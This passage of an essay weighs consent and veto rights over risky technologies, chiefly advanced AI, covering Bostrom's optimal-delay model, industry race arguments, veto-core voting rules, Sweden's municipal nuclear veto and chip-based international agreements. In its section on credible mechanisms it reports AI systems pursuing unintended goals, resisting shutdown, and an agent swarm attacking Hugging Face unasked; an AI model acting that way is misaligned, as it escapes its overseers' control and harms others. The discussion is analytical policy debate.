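Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *p* be the risk of launching today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400. The best delay, in years, is

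*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
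| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays are best when safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety hardly improves, people die while they wait and gain little in return. If it improves very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, so a long delay is unnecessary.

The model exaggerates the cost of a short delay. Its death rate of 1 in 40 would kill 200 million of the world's eight billion people in a year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day come to only 62 million. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, then under the formula, an immediate launch is best for any risk below about 19 per cent. With the actual death rate, that limit drops to about 6 per cent, which is still above the survey's median estimate.

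Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for people who care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and for safety work that goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In these models, the best course is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

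It also counts only people who are already alive. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse that restriction all things considered, but thinks its implications are worth working out. In the earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more. This suggests that the restriction makes more risk seem acceptable, but that some risk can seem acceptable without it.

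Averages also don't show who is harmed. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the share of the population killed. His simplest model would then approve a launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people, as long as the other 4 per cent lived for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Anyone who turned to consent because they distrusted adding up gains and losses across people will have the same objection here.

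### Rescuing and endangering

In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström (2026) complains that Bostrom's paper "says not a word about consent". The omission stands out because the paper uses a comparison with surgery, and surgeons need their patients' consent. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people have the preferences assumed in the model. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000.

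Jan Kulveit makes a related criticism in the LessWrong discussion. He argues that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, but Bostrom's analysis lets a planner decide on the operation without consulting the patient's values. Bostrom replies that the paper considers people's concern for their relatives. He says a grandmother may want a delay for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier launch for hers.

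The comparison also counts against the veto, because with advanced AI everyone is on the same operating table, and a person who refuses for herself also refuses for patients who want to go ahead. Patients' interests can differ sharply. Suppose AI would add twenty years to everyone's life. A woman with eight years left would gain on average from any launch with a risk of death below 71 per cent, but her granddaughter, with sixty years left, would gain only if the risk was below 25 per cent. Bostrom expects old, sick or poor people to have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

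If the grandmother could veto a ban and the granddaughter could veto a launch, nothing would be permissible, as in the logical version of the paralysis argument. A defender of the veto must therefore explain why only the granddaughter has one. Defenders usually give the same answer that consent theorists give to farmers who lose their fertiliser. The launch would endanger the granddaughter, but a ban would take nothing the grandmother was entitled to.

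The grandmother can answer that a ban on AI research does more than leave her alone. If a man keeps surgeons out of an operating theatre until the patient inside dies, he has partly caused her death, even though she was already ill. She can argue that a government that sends inspectors to stop AI research is acting in the same way.

Stopping a rescuer wrongs the person awaiting rescue only if the rescue was morally permissible. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers who could save five people from a rising tide only by driving over a man trapped on the road. They must not do it, and anyone who stops their jeep doesn't wrong the five. In the same way, a ban wrongs the grandmother only if the launch would otherwise be morally permissible. Her objection therefore depends on whether the launch wrongs her granddaughter, so it can't count as a second veto of equal standing.

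A US federal appeals court has rejected even a more modest claim. In 2003 the Abigail Alliance, named after a young woman who died of cancer without getting the experimental drugs she wanted, sued to give terminally ill patients access to drugs that were still being tested. The court ruled in 2007 that the Constitution gave them no such right. Their claim was more modest because the drugs mainly endangered the patients who would take them, whereas advanced AI might also kill people who never wanted it.

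The difference between rescuing and endangering doesn't support a veto. Ambulance drivers go through red lights, which slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, and few people think one pedestrian's refusal should stop them. Foot's rescuers would certainly kill the trapped man, but most people accept a large rescue that poses only a small danger. Failing to rescue is not morally equivalent to endangering, but enough people in need of rescue can still outweigh one person's objection to a small risk.

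This disagreement is mainly moral, since two people could accept all of Bostrom's figures and still differ about whether a company may act on them. Medical progress could make it less important. Yampolskiy thinks narrow AI tools could provide the cures without the danger. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence. But he told his critics that progress in anti-ageing medicine has been slow so far.

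### A ban under another name

If each person had a veto over advanced AI, nobody would ever be permitted to build it, because unanimous consent is practically impossible. If eight billion people decided independently, each could have only about a 1 in 11.5 billion chance of refusing for there to be an even chance that everyone agreed. Well over 100 million babies are also born every year, so some people would always be too young to answer. Nobody seriously disputes this part of the objection.

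Häggström had already rejected individual vetoes for this reason. In *Full speed ahead!* he asks instead for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population".

A veto over extinction risk would bind even the people who wanted to accept the risk, because nobody can accept it only for herself. A defender could point out that many other rights also amount to permanent bans. Each person has a veto over being cut with a knife, and nobody objects that the law against stabbing has no end date. But a patient can waive that right for herself and have her operation, while everyone else keeps theirs.

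According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Casar argues that people would be unable to control it. Opponents can test that claim, and a later Congress could repeal the law if the claim turned out to be false. A person with a veto, however, doesn't need a reason. If fifty years of research reduced the risk to one in a billion, people who had supported the ban because of the danger would have to reconsider, but one holdout with a veto could keep the ban in place.

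Even a pause meant to be short might never end. Bostrom suggests that the people who decide when to launch may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, because by the time they grow old and want the cures, younger people with their own reasons for delay will have replaced them. He thinks competition between developers would usually prevent this, but a single international body with wide discretion might postpone the launch indefinitely. If every person could extend the pause, one person in each generation would be enough to keep it going.

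How bad a permanent ban on superintelligence would be depends largely on a factual question, whether superintelligence can be made safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denies that AI carries fixed odds of disaster and says that careful developers and sensible laws could make the risks "very small". Yampolskiy thinks nobody will ever control a superintelligence. A permanent ban would prevent a catastrophe and lose little if Yampolskiy is right, but it would deprive every later generation of the benefits if Amodei is right.

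Evidence about control can't settle whether one person may keep a ban in force after everyone else is satisfied, because that is a moral question. People who want a ban would do better to argue that the danger is too great. They would then have to say what evidence would change their minds, which a veto lets them avoid.

### If others go ahead

A veto protects people only from developers who obey it. If American companies obeyed and Chinese ones did not, a nurse in Lagos who had refused her consent would still be in danger, possibly from developers she trusted less.

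Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". President Trump opposes even a slowdown. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*).

Häggström gives four explanations for the companies' behaviour, one of which is the idea that somebody else will build it anyway. He adds that an explanation is not automatically an excuse, and compares the companies to players who always cheat their partners in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does.

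A company might go further and deny that it imposes any risk, arguing that its release adds nothing to the danger if a rival would otherwise release an equally dangerous system. But two gunmen who shoot the same victim at the same moment could each argue that he would have died anyway, and neither would be innocent.

Releasing a safer system than a rival's often doesn't make people safer. Suppose the rival's system has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and the company's has a 5 per cent chance. If only the rival releases its system, the risk is 10 per cent. If both release their systems and the risks are independent, it is 14.5 per cent. The company's release makes people safer only if it prevents the rival's release or makes it less dangerous.

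Amodei relies on the second possibility. His "race to the top" means that good practices spread because rivals have to match them to attract staff and customers, not that safe AI gets built before others can build unsafe AI. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies take much more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

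Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to superintelligence to set an example also makes others race there. He points out that a company can set the example from second place, as Amodei admits. That seems a good answer, because the story about recruits is evidence that safety practices spread but gives little reason to think that Anthropic has to be ahead.

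The fear of a Chinese lead in AI also needs more support than it usually gets. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also asks why, if AI became powerful enough to decide everything else, anyone should assume the United States would still control it.

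Even a good excuse of this kind depends on what others would do. If two developers would each stop provided the other did, neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other, and they have a reason to make an agreement. What companies and governments said in 2026 is therefore important evidence of what they would do.

In September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He called this "pacing" and stressed that it didn't mean halting technical progress. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes Altman as saying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered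 the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal.

Governments were less welcoming. Trump refused, and Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development". Yet the White House then took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

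By the end of November, Amodei wanted legislation. One of his proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his view that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that failed to comply could endanger the public. Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that it lasts only 14 days. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

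A company that waits 14 days but recommends 60 to 90 for everyone is behaving as the race argument predicts, restraining itself less when it acts alone than it thinks all companies should. That supports common rules, but it doesn't excuse the companies from seeking them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable. He also points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and questions whether the industry should police itself.

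The race among American companies is now a poor excuse for not slowing down, because their leaders say they favour a slower pace and could ask Congress to impose it on all of them. The race between the United States and China is a stronger excuse, because a hotline is much less than an agreement to stop. Häggström answers that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world. Bostrom worries that research would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries if governments enforced such an agreement weakly, and that strict enforcement might become oppressive and the ban permanent.

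There is little evidence on whether China would stop, or how much harm it would do by leading. It seems clear that a rival's willingness to endanger people doesn't entitle a company to endanger them first, unless doing so makes those people safer. The race objection therefore doesn't answer a person's complaint against the company, but it shows that a veto obeyed in only one country would do little to protect her.

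The 2026 proposals would not give her a veto even at home. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", but under his plan regulators would have the power to hold back a model.

### A doomsday for every technology

People who dislike other technologies could claim the same exception. A woman in Germany feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth, and asked the German Constitutional Court to intervene. The court rejected her complaint in 2010. It held that the size of the alleged disaster didn't excuse her from explaining coherently how the collider could cause it, and that a general distrust of physics was not enough.

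A veto could have the same limit, applying only where opponents can describe a credible mechanism. Häggström's mechanism for AI is that developers may soon build systems far more capable than people, that these systems may acquire goals nobody intended, and that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. Some evidence supports parts of this. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. That would still be far short of human extinction, so the later steps remain conjecture.

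A credible mechanism of harm isn't enough by itself to justify a veto. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that transferred genes between organisms, because the altered bacteria might spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. Scientists agreed on precautions and resumed the work, the feared epidemics never came, and by 1982 regulators had approved human insulin made by altered bacteria. If each person had held a veto, somebody would surely have prolonged the halt, and diabetics would have waited longer for this insulin.

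Requiring expert support as well would rule out a veto on the collider, which hardly any physicist thought dangerous, but allow one on AI, which many of the people building it fear. But the experts who know most about a new technology often work for its developers. Häggström compares the physicists' assessment of the first atomic bomb test with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own but added that "further research is needed". In both cases the project went ahead, and outsiders had little chance to check the assessment. If a veto requires experts to raise the alarm, developers have a reason to discourage them from doing so.

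A third limit would be a stated probability, such as 1 in 1,000. The median estimates for AI from both the researchers and the superforecasters exceed that limit, while even the most cautious bound for the Brookhaven collider was a hundred times below it. Nobody had a reliable figure for genetic engineering in 1974. Opponents would also have reason to exaggerate the estimate and developers to understate it, so the rule would be less precise than it looks.

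Much then depends on who has to prove what. Häggström wants developers to show before deployment that the risk is small. If opponents only had to allege a catastrophe, they could stop any technology, because no amount of testing can reduce the estimated risk to zero. But if they had to prove the danger, they might not be able to do so until the disaster happened. A reasonable compromise would be to make opponents first show a credible mechanism and substantial expert support, and then require developers to show that the probability is below the limit. Developers of advanced AI would probably have to show this, while those behind the collider and phone masts would not.

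With limits like these, the exception need not apply to every technology. The remaining disputes would mostly be about mechanisms and probabilities, which are factual questions, although choosing the acceptable probability is a moral decision. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, and Aaronson would accept twenty times that risk for the sake of knowledge.

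The limits would also change the nature of the veto by making it depend on expert agreement. A man who sincerely believes that phone masts will kill everyone would have no veto because too few experts agree with him, while his neighbour, who fears AI just as sincerely, would have one only as long as enough experts shared her fear.

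## Vetoes held by groups and states

A veto that depends on expert agreement still lets one person stop a project for everyone. Another compromise is to let people block a project only if enough of them refuse. A society could require far more than a bare majority, or give the veto to a state or to the town that would host a dangerous plant.

### Where to set the bar

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) asks which options a society should consent to, given its members' views of them. In the paper's model, each voter reports how good she finds each option and which ones she accepts. A rule then determines which options have society's consent. Any number of options can pass, including all or none, and somebody later chooses among those that passed.

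An approval threshold passes every option that at least a fixed share of voters accept. A 50 per cent threshold is close to majority rule, and a 100 per cent threshold gives each voter a veto, like the *liberum veto* held by each Polish deputy. Dong and colleagues prove that approval thresholds are the only rules that treat all voters alike, treat two options alike if each voter rates them equally, never drop an option because one more person accepts it, and pass or reject each option without regard to the others.

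Requiring slightly less than unanimity removes most of the paralysis. At the earlier refusal rate of 1 in 1,000, about ten of the fertiliser factory's 10,000 neighbours would refuse, so the owners would almost always reach a threshold of 99.5 per cent, which allows fifty refusals. A single holdout could also no longer demand half a million dollars for her signature, because the owners would not need it.

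The threshold leaves those ten people unprotected. It also gives a group either complete power or none. At 90 per cent, 1,001 neighbours can stop the factory but 1,000 cannot. Like the 80 per cent rule in Grill's barracks, it ignores how much each person has at stake. The woman whose house receives all the emissions has one vote in 10,000, so only a threshold of 100 per cent would let her stop the factory alone.

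### A veto in proportion to numbers

A threshold also counts refusals the same way whether or not the people who refuse have anything in common. Three voters who mildly dislike a plan count the same as three who all think it is the worst option. To protect the second group, Dong and colleagues adapt the proportional veto, which the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. It lets a group block a share of the options proportional to the group's size.

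Under their version, the Disapproval Veto Core, a group of *s* voters out of *n* can block an option if every member rejects it and

share of options that every member prefers to it > 1 − *s*/*n*

Suppose ten voters are considering five plans for a site, and three of them rank plan E last. All three therefore prefer the other four plans, which are 0.8 of the options. To block plan E, they must all prefer more than 1 − 3/10, or 0.7, of the options to it, so they can block it whatever the other seven voters think. Two voters who ranked plan E last could not block it, because they would need more than 0.8 and have exactly 0.8.

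The group also has to agree about what is worse. If one of the three thinks plan D is worse than plan E, only three plans remain that they all prefer to E. That is 0.6 of the options, so they lose their veto. An option can survive even when all ten voters reject it, for instance if everybody ranks it second but they have different favourites.

The rule works very differently on a yes-or-no question. If the only options are to build or not to build, everyone who opposes building prefers one option out of two, a share of 0.5. This share exceeds 1 − *s*/10 only if *s* is more than five, so blocking takes six of the ten voters. A minority of four has no protection, because it is entitled to block 40 per cent of the options, and 40 per cent of two is less than one.

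More generally, a group needs more than 1/*m* of the voters to block the option it ranks last out of *m*. This gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list, because changing the list can change what a group can block even if nobody's opinion of the factory changes. If the factory's owners list four designs and the option of no factory, 3,500 neighbours who reject all four designs can block only the one they all like least. If their opponents instead list the factory and four other uses for the land, just over 2,000 neighbours who rank the factory last can stop it.

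A proportional veto is therefore better suited to choosing how to do something than whether to do it. It could help a minority rule out the worst site for a factory, or the most reckless schedule for releasing an AI system. People who think nobody should build the system would need a majority, as in an ordinary vote.

### Giving opponents more weight

Dong and colleagues prefer a variant, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which divides a group's size *s* by the number of people who accept the option instead of by the total number of voters *n*. If four of the ten voters reject building and six accept it, the four have a weight of 4/6, or about 0.67, and can block it because their weight is more than 0.5. Three opponents would have a weight of 3/7, or about 0.43, and could not block it.

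The table gives the smallest group out of ten voters that can block the option it ranks last, if everybody else accepts that option:

| Number of options | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |

On a yes-or-no question where everyone accepts only one side, the variant requires a two-thirds majority. This protects a large minority, but Moulin showed that no rule can guarantee groups more than their proportional share without sometimes rejecting every option. Suppose six voters accept only building and four accept only leaving the site empty. The four can block building and the six can block leaving it empty, so neither option has consent, which is the same deadlock as in the gas leak. In practice the site would probably stay empty, but only because of an assumption about disagreement that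 isn't part of the voting rule.

### Testing the rules on data

Dong and colleagues applied these rules and several others to five data sets. In CoVal, people ranked four AI-generated answers to ethical questions and could mark any as unacceptable. Another data set came from surveys at political elections. Two more contained people's views on who should receive a donated kidney and on how self-driving cars should behave in an accident (the Moral Machine experiment). The fifth consisted of 600 artificial elections.

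The simpler rules each failed where the theory allows them to. The Disapproval Veto Core often passed options that fewer than half the voters accepted, while a majority threshold sometimes passed options that a minority was entitled to block under the veto core:

| Data | Elections | Veto core passed an option without majority support | Majority threshold passed an option the veto core blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
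| CoVal | 319 | 52 | 50 |
| Political surveys | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 |

In the artificial elections, the majority threshold failed the minority 115 times out of 600. The veto core's failures were sometimes extreme. In the political surveys, the least popular option it passed typically had support from only 4 per cent of voters.

The approval-weighted variant passed both tests every time, as the researchers had already proved it would. The experiments are therefore evidence of how often the simpler rules fail, but not of whether people would accept the variant's decisions. For the kidney data, the researchers used the weight each person gave to recipients' features to calculate which recipients she would approve. This is closer to implied consent than to actual consent. Their model also assumes that voters answer honestly, although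 a voter who wanted to stop a plan might gain by falsely calling it the worst.

All three rules had another weakness. In 175 of the CoVal elections, at least one answer was acceptable to everybody, yet each rule also passed answers that somebody rejected in at least 132 of those elections. Adding a step that compares the options in pairs can remove these answers. The same idea seems right for risk. If every neighbour accepts one design for a factory, the owners need a good reason to build another that some neighbours reject.

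### A town that can refuse

Under Sweden's Environmental Code, the government may permit a nuclear facility only if the council of the municipality that would host it approves. The council decides by majority, so the municipality has a veto but individual residents do not.

In 2011 the nuclear waste company SKB applied to bury spent fuel in the bedrock at Forsmark, the site of an existing nuclear power plant in Östhammar municipality. According to Östhammars kommun, the municipality's administration, the council approved the repository on 13 October 2020 by 38 votes to 7, with 3 abstentions. Oskarshamn, which would store and encapsulate the fuel first, had approved its part in 2018. The national government approved the project in January 2022, but the Swedish Government's *Final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (2022) explains that a court still had to set conditions and the radiation safety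 authority had to review the work step by step.

The veto seems to have given local people a say well before the final vote. Östhammar had taken part in the process for over 25 years when it voted. In earlier local referendums, voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, had rejected further investigations, and SKB had gone elsewhere. The approach in *Ethics in Engineering* would have required a proxy group to speak for the people at risk. Here an elected council did so, and the residents could replace it.

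MKG, an environmental group that reviews nuclear waste plans, reports in *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* that some councillors had doubts about the vote and wondered why the municipality was in such a hurry. The government had not yet asked for the municipality's opinion, and the authorities had not finished reviewing an experiment on the corrosion of copper, which the waste canisters are made of. The council's leaders answered that the radiation safety authority did not expect the results to change its judgment.

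In that year's local poll, 82 per cent of respondents supported the repository, according to the British government news story *Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal Facility*. The council therefore represented most residents fairly well, but its veto did not protect those who opposed the repository. Future generations of residents will live above the waste for thousands of years, but they had no vote.

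### When the government may override the town

Östhammars kommun's *Kallelse och ärendelista kommunfullmäktige 13 oktober 2020* (2020), the papers for the council meeting, described to councillors a "veto valve". The government could permit the facility despite a council's refusal if the facility was exceptionally important to the nation and there was no suitable alternative.

Sweden kept both the municipal veto and the government's power to override it in a law that took effect on 17 June 2026. *Lag om regeringens godkännande av kärntekniska anläggningar* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026) requires approval from every municipality in the area that a facility's plan covers, and each approval lasts five years. The government may override a refusal only for the storage or final disposal of nuclear material or waste. The facility must also be exceptionally important to the nation, and there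 must be no better site and no suitable site already designated in another municipality that would probably accept it.

The government cannot override a refusal to host a reactor. The Swedish Government's *En mer ändamålsenlig prövning av kärntekniska anläggningar* (2026), the bill that proposed the law, lets companies use the older Environmental Code procedure instead. That procedure allows no override for reactors either, according to Elforsk's *Tillståndsprövning för kärnkraft*.

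The difference fits the distinction between creating a danger and dealing with one that already exists, though the law doesn't give this as its reason. A country can choose not to build a reactor, but it has to put existing waste somewhere. By the same reasoning, a group's veto over a new AI system is easier to defend than a veto over measures to contain one that is already dangerous.

The Swedish veto also has a geographical limit. A neighbouring municipality outside the planned area cannot refuse, even if an accident could spread radiation across the boundary. Parliament can also abolish a veto that rests on an ordinary law, so a minority keeps such a veto only as long as the national majority allows. *Riksdagen röstar om avskaffat kommunalt veto mot uranbrytning*, a June 2026 report in the party newspaper Aktuellt i Politiken, said that parliament was about to vote on abolishing the municipal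 veto over uranium mining and that the proposal was expected to pass.

### The cost of speaking up

A group with a formal veto may still be afraid to use it. In *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, Krick (2017) uses case studies of consensus bodies, which adopt a proposal if nobody openly objects, to explain why their members rarely block a decision.

One reason is that these bodies expect members to raise concerns early and then help find a compromise. Once a decision is taking shape, each person who accepts it makes it harder for the next to object, and anyone who objects without a new argument risks the group's contempt.

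Veto power is also unequal. The World Trade Organization usually decides by consensus, but a small country that objects alone can face more pressure than it can bear, while a large trading power can hold out. In expert committees, an objection may count only if the other members accept the argument behind it, so the objection of a neighbour who simply did not want the risk would probably not count.

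Finally, many of these bodies can take a majority vote if they fail to agree, so an objection leads to a vote instead of blocking the decision. In 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, threatened to veto the European Council's choice for president of the European Commission. The rules allowed a decision by qualified majority, so the leaders voted, and only Hungary's prime minister joined Cameron in opposing the candidate.

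Krick contrasts this with a formal unanimity vote, in which weaker members may still give in but nobody questions their right to refuse. Östhammar's procedure was closer to that. The law explicitly granted the veto, the council voted, and seven members openly opposed the repository. But the veto valve resembles the majority vote in the background, because a council that expects the government to override its veto has less reason to refuse and more reason to ask for good terms. Nothing in the record of the Östhammar vote suggests that this decided the outcome.

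People who want a usable veto should prefer written rules, recorded votes and a requirement of active approval, so that silence does not count as consent. These features do not protect a member who depends on other members for money or security.

### One signature for each state

A town's veto over a nuclear waste repository can protect its residents because the danger is local. If Östhammar had refused, SKB could have looked for a site where other people would bear the risk. If a town refuses to host a data centre for training a dangerous AI system, the company can build it elsewhere, and the town is no safer. A veto can protect a group from extinction only if it applies wherever the work takes place, which would require an agreement between states.

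Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how such an agreement might work using a proposed technology that would build safeguards into AI chips. States could use these safeguards to check that others were following agreed rules, or to prevent the chips from breaking the rules. In the simplest arrangement, every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would have to sign any change to the rules.

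This gives each approver a veto, but not necessarily the power to prevent danger. The state most comfortable with the existing risk can block a change that would tighten the rules. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the most risk-tolerant approver would largely determine how much risk everyone bears, and that adding approvers would tend to make this worse. Vetoes in the United Nations Security Council have the same weakness. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine.

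The result reverses if permission expires unless everybody renews it. Suppose three states would accept extinction risks of up to 0.01, 1 and 2 per cent. If the rules are lax and all three states must agree to tighten them, the third can keep the limit at 2 per cent. If all work stops unless all three agree to continue, the first can hold the limit to 0.01 per cent. Every state has a veto in both cases, and only the default when they disagree is different. Unanimity likewise protected whoever benefited from the existing arrangement in Buchanan and Tullock's smoky plant example.

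Aarne and Petrie do suggest that permission should expire regularly, for example every three months, so that the rules keep up with the technology. But they worry that one state could then threaten to shut down the whole industry unless the others made concessions. Their basic plan therefore also falls back on a vote, in which some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the existing rules. A state that refused to sign could block new rules, but development would continue under the old ones.

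They also consider accepting the veto in full, so that AI development could continue only with the consent of all the major parties. They say this "could be seen as a justified requirement" because AI development might endanger the whole of humanity, but they don't recommend it outright. The requirement would be more practical if the rules could separate research on new systems from the use of existing ones, so that a refusal stopped the research but left hospitals and offices with the software they already had.

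This scheme is the closest of these arrangements to a veto over catastrophic AI risk, and it avoids some of the objections to giving every person a veto. If each party independently agrees with probability 0.99, five approvers will all agree 95 per cent of the time, whereas the United Nations' 193 members would do so only about 14 per cent of the time. States also have officials who can study the evidence and negotiate. But a state can hold out for money or power as easily as a neighbour can, and a government that had secretly evaded the controls could refuse to sign in order to hold back its rivals. The scheme also depends on technology that does not yet exist and on a level of trust that governments do not yet have in one another.

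Requiring a supermajority of states would prevent one government from blocking the rest, but it would also let the others pass rules that harmed that government. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on enough votes to block new rules by themselves. They suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver and so share a veto.

For the nurse in Lagos, that share would be very small. Nigeria might want to refuse an AI project and lose the vote within its bloc, or the Nigerian government might approve a project that most Nigerians opposed. Even if the government followed public opinion, she could be in the minority. People in a powerful state without free elections would have no say in how their government used its veto.
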